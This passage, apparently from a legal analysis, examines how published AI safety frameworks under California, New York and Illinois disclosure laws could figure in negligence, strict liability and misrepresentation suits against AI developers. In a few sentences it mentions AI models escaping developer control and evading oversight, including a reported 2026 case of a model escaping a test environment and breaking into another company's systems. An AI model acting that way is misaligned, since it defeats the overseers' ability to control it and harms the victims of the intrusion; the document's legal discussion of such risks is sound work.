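The finding is more useful for answering a developer who argues that lawmakers considered catastrophic AI risk and chose to require only disclosure, so the court should not require more. The patient's lawyer can cite the finding and the savings clause as evidence that lawmakers expected developers to take care as well. The reference to proportion also fits Hand's formula, under which a greater expected loss justifies a more expensive precaution.

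The finding that publishing frameworks was already an industry best practice is less useful to the patient, because it could help prove a custom of publishing frameworks but not a custom of outside testing.

### Negligence per se: can the patient use the violation to prove breach?

California's rule on negligence per se is in the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*. A court presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four conditions hold:

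1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused the death or injury.
3. The injury resulted from the kind of occurrence that the law was meant to prevent.
4. The injured person belonged to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two and the judge decides the others, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), a standard jury instruction. A developer can therefore defeat the presumption before trial by persuading the judge either that the law was not meant to prevent this kind of occurrence or that the plaintiff is outside the group it was meant to protect.

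Under negligence per se, the patient would bring an ordinary negligence claim and use the statute to prove one part of it. Because the doctrine is not a separate right to sue, it could matter even though SB 53 creates no private right of action. New York's wording makes this argument harder. The RAISE Act creates no private right of action "associated with violations" of it, and a developer would argue that this phrase covers a negligence claim based on a violation. The patient would reply that the right to sue for negligence already existed and that the savings clause protects it.

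The effect of a violation also differs by state. New York courts generally treat violation of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, which a defendant can rebut by showing that it acted reasonably.

**Violation.** The patient's argument from the text of SB 53 is simple. The statute requires the developer to comply with its own framework, and the developer did not. But a framework is not itself a statute or regulation, and no public body chose what this one requires. The jury instruction quotes a California Supreme Court decision, *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), which explains that courts borrow standards from statutes because a legislature has drawn a general standard from the community's experience. That reason hardly applies to a standard that one company wrote and can revise.

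It would also produce odd results if one developer promised two weeks of outside testing and a competitor promised none, because skipping the tests would create a presumption of negligence against only the first. Legislatures often give legal force to privately written rules, such as electrical codes, but they usually choose a particular text that applies to everyone. The patient can respond that SB 53 itself makes noncompliance unlawful, and that a court need only enforce the choice lawmakers made. The law is less than a year old, and a judge could reasonably go either way. The patient would have a much better chance with a precise promise than with a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards, since a jury could hardly tell whether the developer had broken the vaguer one.

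The plaintiff must show that the violation itself caused the injury. If the developer ran every test but published its report a week late, the delay would almost never have caused the patient's injury. A skipped test is a better basis for the claim, but the patient must still connect it to the attack. California law may help the plaintiff a little. In a passage quoted with the jury instruction, a state appeal court held that once a plaintiff shows a violation and a substantial probability that it caused the injury, the defendant must prove that it did not.

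**Type of harm.** This requirement is probably the patient's biggest problem. The usual illustration is *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English case about sheep that a storm washed off a ship's deck. The shipowner had ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and pens would have saved the sheep. But the order was meant to stop the spread of disease, so the sheep's owner could not base a claim on the violation.

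A developer would argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent catastrophes, not a criminal's attack that injured one patient. The patient could reply that the statute's casualty and damage thresholds describe how large a risk developers must plan for, not how many people must be hurt before a court may consider the violation. Testing that stops a model from shutting down a hundred hospitals would also stop it from shutting down one. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in support of its purposes, which helps the patient's argument, but a judge may well be reluctant to read "catastrophic" as including an injury to one person.

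Other plaintiffs would have a better case. SB 53 also defines "critical safety incidents", which developers must report, and some of these have no minimum number of victims. These include the theft of a model's weights and a loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured one person, that person could argue that lawmakers had this kind of incident in mind. The developer would answer that the definition only determines what it must report afterwards. That is a fair point, but the framework must also cover how a developer manages the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use.

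**Protected group.** SB 53's findings refer repeatedly to protecting the public, which includes the patient. A developer might argue that the law protects people only by informing them and the government. That argument fits the duty to publish a framework better than the separate duty to comply with it, which would have little point if lawmakers cared only about information.

If the patient establishes all four conditions, the developer can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. A developer whose outside testers suddenly went bankrupt might succeed if it hired the best replacements it could find, but one that skipped the test to beat a competitor would not. If the judge refuses to apply the presumption, the patient can still prove negligence in the ordinary way, using the framework as evidence under *Dillenbeck*.

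### Does following the law protect a developer?

A developer that complied with its framework will want the jury to know. Under section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have done more. A court will not hold a defendant negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute prohibited. None of the disclosure laws creates a safe harbour from negligence claims.

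A defendant can follow the rules and still lose. In *Jacobs Farm/Del Cabo v. Western Farm Service* (2010), a case cited with California's jury instruction, pesticides that a company had sprayed on nearby fields evaporated and drifted in the fog onto an organic farm's herbs. The company argued that it had obeyed the pesticide laws, but the appeals court upheld a jury verdict for the farm. Safety statutes usually set a minimum, and lawmakers can't anticipate every danger that a careful company would notice.

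Complying with regulations is occasionally enough to meet the standard of care. *Ramirez v. Plough* concerned a child who suffered severe brain damage after his mother, who read only Spanish, gave him aspirin with a warning label in English. The California Supreme Court held that the manufacturer did not have to print the warning in Spanish, because regulators required it only in English and were better placed than a court to decide. A developer could not easily use that reasoning under SB 53, since no regulator decides which tests or safeguards are sufficient.

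Following a framework is therefore fairly weak evidence of care on its own. It shows that the developer did what it said it would do, much as Wal-Mart might have shown that its staff followed the store manual. Compliance would be more persuasive if the framework adopted a respected national or international standard. From 2028, a developer can also point to a favourable audit under Illinois law, though the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, not whether its precautions were reasonable. The audit may also help plaintiffs, because the auditor must describe any material deviations from those duties and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

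### What plaintiffs can find out

Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. A plaintiff might learn that a developer removed test results for security reasons without learning what the results were.

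Other documents go only to the government. Developers report critical safety incidents to state agencies and send them regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. In all three states these reports are exempt from public records laws, so a journalist or lawyer can't obtain them with an ordinary request. Illinois also exempts the unredacted audit report and the auditor's working papers if a state agency holds them. The public gets annual incident summaries, from which the agencies remove identifying details.

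But none of the three statutes prevents a plaintiff from seeking the same information from the developer in discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and sworn testimony. An exemption from public records requests limits what the government must release to the public, and does not keep the developer's own copy secret from a court. The patient's lawyer could ask for the unredacted framework, incident reports, test records and emails about the decision to skip the test, and could question the employees who made that decision.

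Discovery has limits. A developer can withhold confidential legal advice, including its lawyers' opinion on whether a release would violate the framework, and can object to revealing trade secrets. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeal court refused to make a tyre company hand over a rubber formula because the injured plaintiffs had not shown that they needed it to prove their case. Plaintiffs would find it easier to justify a request for test results about the weakness that a criminal exploited than for details of how a developer trains its models. Judges often deal with such disputes by letting only the lawyers and experts see the documents, so the public may never learn what they contain.

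The five-year rule covers only information that the developer removed from published documents, not every test log or email. A separate duty to preserve evidence applies once the developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but by then it may have deleted some records routinely.

A plaintiff must also reach discovery, and a federal judge can dismiss the lawsuit before then if the complaint does not contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. The disclosure laws may help plaintiffs considerably here. A large developer must publish a report with each new model and disclose in it the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing the model's risks. If the developer promises two weeks of outside testing in its framework but mentions no outside testers in its release report, the patient's lawyer can allege a broken promise from public documents alone. A developer that conceals the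 omission also risks violating the ban on false statements.

### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court must presume a defect, unless the company rebuts the presumption, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement in EU or national law intended to protect against the risk of that damage. The limit to requirements aimed at that risk resembles California's type-of-harm condition. Publishing a voluntary promise does not by itself make it a mandatory requirement. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it is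 unclear whether courts will treat that as a product safety requirement. The directive's evidence rule may be more useful to claimants, because a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and must presume a defect, again subject to rebuttal, if the company does not comply.

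## How would a published framework count in a negligence case against an AI developer?

A jury could treat a published framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do, but not as conclusive proof. Like other internal rules, it would probably help a plaintiff most in proving that the developer knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. Proving that the developer's carelessness caused the injury is usually harder, though showing that the developer broke a commitment in its framework may help a little.

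### Who argues that frameworks set a benchmark

A framework can serve as a benchmark only if courts give weight to safety standards that no law requires and frameworks are good evidence of those standards. Legal scholars have said much more about voluntary standards in general than about frameworks.

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that industry standards and best practices would help courts decide what reasonable care requires of AI developers, and that regulators could encourage companies to write them. Their argument supports using frameworks in court, but they made it before California, New York or Illinois required any.

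Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through tort law, because courts can look past what companies usually do and ask what would be reasonable, as Hand did with the tugs' radios. Their main example is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In a supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests that companies plan how they would halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They think a developer without such a plan may already be falling short of reasonable care. They add that their argument is stronger when companies have publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks and committed to safety standards, as leading developers did in promises to the White House in 2023.

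The point about public commitments applies to frameworks, but "legal force" is too strong. Hand found the tug owners liable because radios were cheap and useful, not because anyone had recommended them. NIST lets companies apply its guide as suits their needs and resources, and Kierans and colleagues accept that such standards do not automatically bind a court. A plaintiff has a better argument now than when they wrote, because most of the frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting development. A lawyer could point to what developers promise as well as to what NIST suggests.

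*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) gives the fullest defence of negligence as the main basis for suing frontier developers. One common objection to negligence is that judges and juries can't see how a model reaches its outputs. Ramakrishnan answers that they don't need to, because courts could judge an AI developer as they judge manufacturers in cases about cars, by looking at its policies, release decisions and safety record. A framework is one of these policies, so a court taking this approach would want to read it.

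Ramakrishnan cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, including the finding about due care, as examples of what lawmakers have asked of developers, not as a source of the negligence standard. Brookings connects SB 53 with a duty of care, but not through the frameworks. The claim that a framework published under these laws can help set the standard of care is therefore an inference from these scholars' premises. The inference is fairly direct, because the companies that write frameworks know the technology and its dangers better than almost anyone else.

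Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Published frameworks would then matter less, because courts would focus more on what the developer built than on what it promised.

### Four uses of a framework

A plaintiff's lawyer can use a framework to prove that the risk was foreseeable, that a precaution was feasible, that the developer broke its own rule, or that a rival takes more precautions. The same framework may be good evidence of one of these points and useless for another.

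A developer that names cyberattacks as a severe risk in its framework would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable. Foreseeability matters for causation as well as breach, because modern courts tend to find that a criminal's act breaks the link between the defendant and the injury only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that companies' own warnings about misuse make that defence harder. They also caution that foreseeability is flexible, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. Even a vague framework can help to show foreseeability, since a company can acknowledge a danger without promising any specific response.

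A promise to carry out a test is also evidence that the test was practical, especially if the developer ran the same test on its previous model. A single competitor's practice can show feasibility too. In *The T.J. Hooper*, only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, which showed that a tug company could do so even though it was not the custom.

Evidence that the developer broke its own rule is stronger, though a Virginia judge would probably exclude it. The plaintiff also needs a rule precise enough that a breach can be proved, and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is too vague for that.

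Comparing the defendant with its rivals avoids the problem of vague wording, but an industry custom is harder to prove when only a few companies build frontier models and their frameworks differ. One company might promise outside testing before every release, another might promise it only for models much more capable than their predecessors, and a third might rely on its own staff for testing.

A court could find an industry custom even though the number of companies is small. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case about a tenant injured by a shattered shower door, New York's highest court held that a custom need not be universal, as long as it is well enough defined that people in the business should know about it. The differences between frameworks are a bigger obstacle to proving a custom. An expert could probably testify that frontier developers test for dangerous cyber capabilities before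 a release, but not that they all spend two weeks on it.

The plaintiff must also prove what the rivals actually do. The exception to the hearsay rule that let in the police bulletins in *Dillenbeck* does not cover a rival's framework, so the plaintiff will probably need an expert or a witness from the rival company. Experts may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testing organisations depend on the big developers' goodwill for access to models and employ those developers' former staff, who may still own shares in their old companies. Academics also have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

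### One attack, three frameworks

In the hospital case, a criminal used a newly released model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffered brain damage. Suppose the developer's framework names cyberattacks as a severe risk, and the developer has four main rivals. The other facts differ across three versions of the case.

| | Developer's promise | What the developer did | What its rivals do |
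|---|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | Two weeks of outside testing before every release | Skipped the testing to beat a competitor | Two of the four do similar testing |
| Weak framework | "Appropriate" testing | Two days of tests by its own staff | Three of the four do about two weeks of outside testing |
| Kept promise | Two weeks of outside testing before every release | Did the testing and fixed what the testers found, but they missed the weakness that the criminal used | None does more |

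### Duty

The framework probably makes little difference to whether the judge recognises a duty of care. All three versions of the framework acknowledge the danger of cyberattacks, which helps the patient show that the attack was foreseeable. But a foreseeable danger does not always create a duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers owed no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The danger was foreseeable, but the court worried about the consequences of so much liability.

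Judges are especially reluctant to hold a company liable when it sells an ordinary product that someone else misuses. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check that their customers have driving licences. Judges are more willing to do so when a company holds something extremely dangerous. After anthrax letters killed a newspaper employee in 2001, his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax came from one of its laboratories. The Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse.

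A general-purpose AI model has something in common with both the car and the anthrax. Ramakrishnan thinks judges should dismiss some misuse claims early, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop developers from offering widely useful capabilities, but also thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse. States may well disagree, as they have over lawsuits against gun manufacturers. A developer's framework could help a judge decide which comparison fits a particular case better. A developer that had classified its own model as capable of attacking well-defended systems would have trouble arguing that the model is like a family car.

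### Breach

In the broken promise version, the jury learns that the developer considered outside testing necessary, told the public that it would do it and then skipped it for commercial reasons. This is strong evidence of breach, but the developer can still win on that issue. Suppose the testing costs $3 million, including the delay, and would cut the chance of such an attack from 4% to 2%. If an attack causes $200 million of harm on average, the testing prevents $4 million of expected harm (2% of $200 million), and a reasonable developer would do it. But if the developer's own staff had already cut the chance to 2.5%, outside testing would prevent only $1 million of expected harm, so skipping it would not be negligent even though the developer had promised to do it.

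The developer may also object that it promised the testing to prevent catastrophes, not an attack on one hospital. That objection could hurt its case, because Hand's formula counts all the foreseeable harm that a precaution would prevent. If the same testing would halve a 0.01% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe, it would prevent another $2.5 million in expected harm. With the $1 million from smaller attacks, the total would again exceed the testing's $3 million cost.

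Proximate cause limits which plaintiffs can rely on a skipped test. The patient probably satisfies this requirement, because the hospital attack is a smaller example of the danger that the testing was meant to reduce. But a teenager harmed by a chatbot's advice could not win by showing that the developer had skipped a cybersecurity test. This limit is serious because most of the early lawsuits against AI developers concern individual injuries from chatbots. Other documents may be better benchmarks than safety frameworks in these cases. Ramakrishnan notes that most published evaluations have focused on catastrophic risks, but developers have more recently committed to significant testing for child safety and mental health.

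In the version with the weak framework, the developer never promised outside testing, so the patient has to rely on what the rivals do. Three out of four is good evidence of custom, though the jury may accept that two days of in-house tests were enough. The cost-benefit analysis is the same with or without a promise. Vague wording therefore protects the developer from one kind of evidence but not from a finding of negligence. It also makes the patient's case more expensive, because the patient must pay an expert to explain industry practice.

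In the version where the developer kept its promise and no rival does more, the framework helps the developer. The jury could still find that a reasonable developer would have taken some other precaution, such as watching for suspicious use after release. Ramakrishnan expects a company's lawyers to tell its executives that meeting or exceeding best practice will give it some protection, and it should in a case like this. The developer would lose that protection if its testers had found the weakness and it had released the model without fixing it.

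### Causation

In the broken promise version, the patient has to show what the testing would have found, what the developer would have done about it, and whether a rival's model would have helped the criminal just as much. Suppose the patient's chances of being right on these points are 80%, 80% and 70%. The patient is more likely than not to be right on each, but if the three are independent, the chance of being right on all of them is only about 45%. Jurors are unlikely to multiply the figures, but the developer's lawyer can try to raise doubt about any of the three points.

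The framework may help show how the developer would have reacted to a bad test result. If the developer promised to hold back any model that failed the test, it will struggle to argue that it would have released this one anyway. AI cases may also offer evidence that most negligence cases lack. If the developer has kept a copy of the model, experts can run the skipped test on it and try the same attack on a rival's model. The developer will reply that testers who already know about an attack are more likely to find the weakness it exploits.

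Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written on AI liability, sees causation as a major weakness of negligence. As Ramakrishnan presents the argument, models are so opaque that an injured person often cannot show that more testing would have prevented the harm.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed rules of proof that would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving claims. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the injured person would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), staff at a naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and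 that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

Some courts have gone further. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw them drown, and the California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failures had not caused the deaths. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain learned that a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier was missing, and did not turn back to search. A federal appeals court allowed full damages, although the sailor may well have already been dead.

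These decisions help the hospital patient with some gaps in the evidence more than others. In *Haft*, the hotel's own negligence contributed to the lack of evidence, because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that skips a test is in a similar position, because nobody knows what the test would have found. But the developer did not create the uncertainty about whether a rival's model would have worked just as well for the attacker. Ramakrishnan would let judges be lenient about that uncertainty too, since some cases could not otherwise reach a jury. A court could reasonably refuse, however, because such leniency would make one company pay for an attack that its competitors' models might equally have enabled.

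Courts are more willing to relax the rules on causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. Juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, and Ramakrishnan thinks a plaintiff with a strong case on breach can expect some leeway on causation. Evidence that the developer deliberately broke its promise may therefore help the patient on causation as well as breach. In the weak framework version, the patient has the same gaps in proof but less obvious wrongdoing to make up for them. In the kept promise version, the patient must first identify a precaution that the developer should have taken but did not, because otherwise there is no carelessness to connect with the injury.

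### Harm

The patient's brain damage satisfies this element in all three versions. A nearby clinic that lost only income would struggle to satisfy it, even if the developer had broken every promise in its framework.

Ramakrishnan would expand the duty of care to cover some financial and emotional harm, but only when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as an AI sales agent defrauding a customer. Ramakrishnan argues partly that companies publicly promised governments they would guard against such behaviour, and governments may have regulated less as a result, so the companies should not now be able to deny responsibility. Lawyers call this estoppel, and it normally requires the injured person to have relied on the promise, but here the government relied on it partly on the public's behalf.

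The argument could extend to frameworks, since California lawmakers let developers choose their precautions and required them to take the ones they chose. It would still not help the clinic much, because a human criminal was behind the attack.

### What changes under strict liability

Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI, under which a developer would pay for certain harms even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The jury would no longer need to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, so a framework would lose its main use as evidence. A plaintiff would not need to show that the developer had broken its published commitments, and the developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had kept them.

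According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that negligence depends on whether a company carried out an activity carefully, not on whether it should have carried it out at all. A truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find that choice negligent if the driver drove well. Similarly, Weil argues, a developer may take every known precaution and still release a model that causes harm in ways nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. A court could not then identify a reasonable precaution the developer had missed.

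Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. A developer that told a jury it had released a dangerous model because it could not make it safer would risk punitive damages.

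That answer works well for a model that the developer knew was very dangerous. It is less convincing in the version where the developer kept its promise, since the known problems had been fixed and the model may be useful to millions of people. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against the risk before calling the release negligent, and Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes refuse to let juries decide such questions. The patient would probably get nothing under negligence, but could recover under strict liability without proving that anyone had been careless.

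The case against strict liability is that it could discourage useful work, because developers would pay for all the harm their models cause without receiving all the benefits. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft. Weil responds that governments should subsidise beneficial AI directly. But under a general subsidy, developers would have just as much reason to make their models refuse requests for useful code that a few people might misuse, and a subsidy precise enough to change that would be very hard to run.

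Limiting strict liability to unusually dangerous capabilities would avoid some of these problems. American law already imposes it for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, though courts have generally not applied it to companies that sell dangerous things to others. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between ordinary and abnormally dangerous capabilities. Frameworks might help here, because developers already draw such lines when they set capability thresholds. A plaintiff could argue that a model in the developer's highest tier was abnormally dangerous. But each developer chooses its own tiers, so it could reduce its liability by raising the threshold for the highest one.

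Negligence and strict liability also differ when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer would count only $5 billion of that damage when choosing among three safety programmes, because it can't lose more than it owns.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected damage to everyone | Developer's expected loss under strict liability | Developer's total cost |
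|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. If it expected a jury to accept the advanced programme as reasonable, it would pay $50 million for that programme to avoid the $60 million total cost of the basic one. If only the comprehensive programme would satisfy a jury, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. So on these figures, negligence does better than strict liability only if the standard of care is neither too low nor too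 expensive. A well-chosen industry benchmark could therefore be useful, because the developer would know in advance what a jury was likely to accept.

### Products liability and punitive damages

Products liability, the law on injuries from defective products, mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence. Courts have not settled whether AI models are products, although at least one federal trial judge has treated a chatbot as one. If they are, the patient could argue that the model's design was defective. Under one of California's tests, once the patient has shown that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. If the company's own framework describes a working safeguard, it would be good evidence on both points. So would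 a rival's framework, with a suitable witness.

But most promises in frameworks are about what the company does rather than how the model is built. A skipped test, a careless release decision or a failure by staff to notice suspicious use fits awkwardly into a claim about design. Ramakrishnan also points out that products liability generally covers only products a company has sold or distributed. It would not cover a model that was stolen from the developer or that the developer used only internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The victim of that kind of harm would need to rely on negligence law, and the developer's promises about internal use would still matter.

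Courts can also judge a design by what consumers expect, and a developer's published promises could help show those expectations. This test would not necessarily help a bystander such as the patient. After a bomber used fertiliser to blow up a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, victims sued the alleged manufacturer. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected their products liability claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

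Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing an idea from products liability for negligence cases. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff would then have less need of a framework to prove breach. But one suggested test for a malfunction is whether the model acted contrary to the developer's own specific intentions, and published documents would be an obvious place to look for evidence of those intentions.

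Frameworks may matter most in claims for punitive damages, whichever rule of liability applies. In California, a plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of others' safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior decision-maker must have been responsible for the conduct or approved it. In the broken promise version, the framework shows that the developer knew about the danger, and an email from an executive ordering staff to skip the test could provide much of the other evidence needed. A jury might still decide that the executive honestly believed the in-house tests were good enough. The weak framework is much less useful to the patient, because a developer can fall behind its rivals without consciously disregarding anyone's safety. In the kept promise version,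 a claim for punitive damages would almost certainly fail.

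## When can a published safety commitment support a misrepresentation claim?

A published safety commitment can support a misrepresentation claim if it was false or misleading and someone relied on it. An honest promise that the developer later breaks is usually not enough, so the claim is strongest for a business that chose a model because of a specific false statement about how the developer had tested it. A physically injured person who never saw the statement can also sometimes win if somebody else acted on it.

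### When a promise counts as a false statement

Suppose the developer in the hospital case was choosing between two sentences for its framework. The vague one is "We are committed to testing our models rigorously before release," and the precise one is "Before every release, outside specialists will spend two weeks trying to get the model to break into computer networks."

The vague sentence is probably puffery, praise too general for a reasonable person to rely on. Courts usually treat opinions and predictions the same way. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation*, a misrepresentation must ordinarily be an affirmation of fact. But according to *Fraudulent Misrepresentation in California*, a guide from the legal research company Trellis, an opinion the speaker doesn't hold can be deceit if the listener was entitled to rely on it. A chief scientist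 who announces "we believe this model is safe" after telling colleagues the opposite has misstated a fact about their own beliefs.

The precise sentence is not puffery, but it describes the developer's future conduct. The plaintiff must therefore still identify a fact that the developer misstated or hid, and the wording affects how easy that is.

| What makes the statement false or misleading | Vague sentence | Precise sentence |
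|---|---|---|
| The developer never meant to keep the promise | Hard to prove, because almost any testing would keep it | Fraud, if the developer had already decided not to hire outside specialists |
| The developer falsely claims to have kept the promise | "We tested this model rigorously" is mostly opinion | "Outside specialists tested this model for two weeks" is false if they did not |
| The developer leaves out a fact that changes the meaning | Misleading only in extreme cases, such as when the developer ran no tests at all | Misleading if the specialists tested an earlier and weaker version |
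| The developer changes its practice but leaves the statement on its website | Probably still true | Misleading once the developer stops using outside specialists |

A promise implies that the person making it intends to keep it, so an insincere promise is a false statement about intention. In *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996), Andrew Lazar had left his family's company in New York because Rykoff-Sexton promised him a secure job in Los Angeles with significant raises. He alleged that the company was already planning a merger that would eliminate the job and that its policy limited raises to 2 or 3 percent a year. The California Supreme Court allowed his fraud claim to proceed.

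Lazar could point to facts from the time of the promise. The Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie* advises lawyers that plaintiffs need such facts because breaking a promise does not by itself prove that it was insincere. Against a developer, good evidence would be a launch schedule that was drawn up before the framework went online and left no room for two weeks of testing. The hospital patient has weaker evidence. The developer skipped the test because a competitor was about to launch, which suggests that it changed its mind after publishing the framework.

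A carelessly made promise is not enough to support a misrepresentation claim. In *Tarmann v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1991), Ceil Tarmann alleged that another driver's insurer had promised to pay for her car repairs as soon as the garage finished them, and then refused. The California Court of Appeal declined to create a claim for a "negligent false promise", because someone who unreasonably expects to keep a promise is still sincere. A developer that promised outside testing without checking whether any testing firm was available could therefore defeat a negligent misrepresentation claim.

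Tarmann's fraud claim failed for a different reason. She could not name the employees who had made the promise, as California normally requires when the defendant is a corporation. Frameworks often have no named author, but courts relax the rule when the defendant must already know the missing details. A developer knows who approved its framework, so the rule should be less of an obstacle than it was for Tarmann.

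A false claim of compliance is much easier to challenge, because the developer is describing something that has already happened. Even a developer that believed the claim can be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it had no reasonable ground for the belief. The disclosure laws also forbid many such claims.

Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1901. Concealment* (2025), a defendant can be liable for disclosing some facts while intentionally withholding others, if the omission makes the disclosure deceptive. For example, a developer might truthfully report that specialists attacked its model for two weeks, but leave out that the model broke into every network they tried it on.

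Statements that become untrue later are harder to use. A framework may be accurate in January but wrong by June because the developer has cancelled its testing contracts. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017), which Trellis quotes, a California appeals court held that a duty to disclose must arise from direct dealings between the parties and does not extend to the public at large. A business that renewed its contract with the developer in July could therefore argue that it should have been told about the change, but someone with no connection to the developer could not.

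### Who has to rely on the statement?

According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1907. Reliance*, the plaintiff must have actually and reasonably relied on the statement, but it need not have been the only reason for the plaintiff's decision.

A paying user, such as a bank, could show reliance if it compared several developers' frameworks before choosing a model, especially if its purchasing records mention the outside testing. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1906. Misrepresentations Made to Persons Other Than the Plaintiff* (2025) allows a claim even if the developer never spoke to the bank directly, as long as the developer addressed a group that included the bank or reasonably expected someone to repeat the statement to it. An ordinary subscriber who never opened the framework has no such claim. Even the bank could lose if it relied on a two-year-old framework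 that warned that testing practices might change.

The bank would face another difficulty if the developer had been careless rather than dishonest. For purely financial losses, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts generally limits liability for negligent misrepresentation to a small group of people whom the speaker meant to influence. It makes an exception for a speaker with a public duty to provide information, who can be liable to everyone the duty was meant to protect. The bank could argue that the disclosure laws create such a duty. The developer would reply that those laws are meant to protect the public from catastrophes rather than to protect businesses from bad purchases.

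An investor who read the framework and then bought shares in the developer has relied on it directly. In a federal securities case, an investor who never read it may still have a claim if the shares trade in an efficient public market. Under *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), courts can presume that the market price reflected the false statement and that the investor relied on that price. The presumption does not normally help people who invest privately.

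**A bystander.** The hospital patient did not rely on the framework, and so needs a rule that counts someone else's reliance.

### Can an injured bystander use someone else's reliance?

Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who carelessly gives someone false information can be liable for physical harm the recipient suffers by reasonably acting on it. The person can also be liable for physical harm to third parties whom they should have expected the recipient's action to endanger. Section 310 contains a similar rule for deliberate falsehoods.

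The California Supreme Court applied both sections in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School Dist.* (1997). Officials in three school districts had written glowing references for a former employee, Robert Gadams, although they allegedly knew about complaints of sexual misconduct with students. One wrote that he would not hesitate to recommend Gadams "for any position". A fourth district hired Gadams, who allegedly molested a 13-year-old student there.

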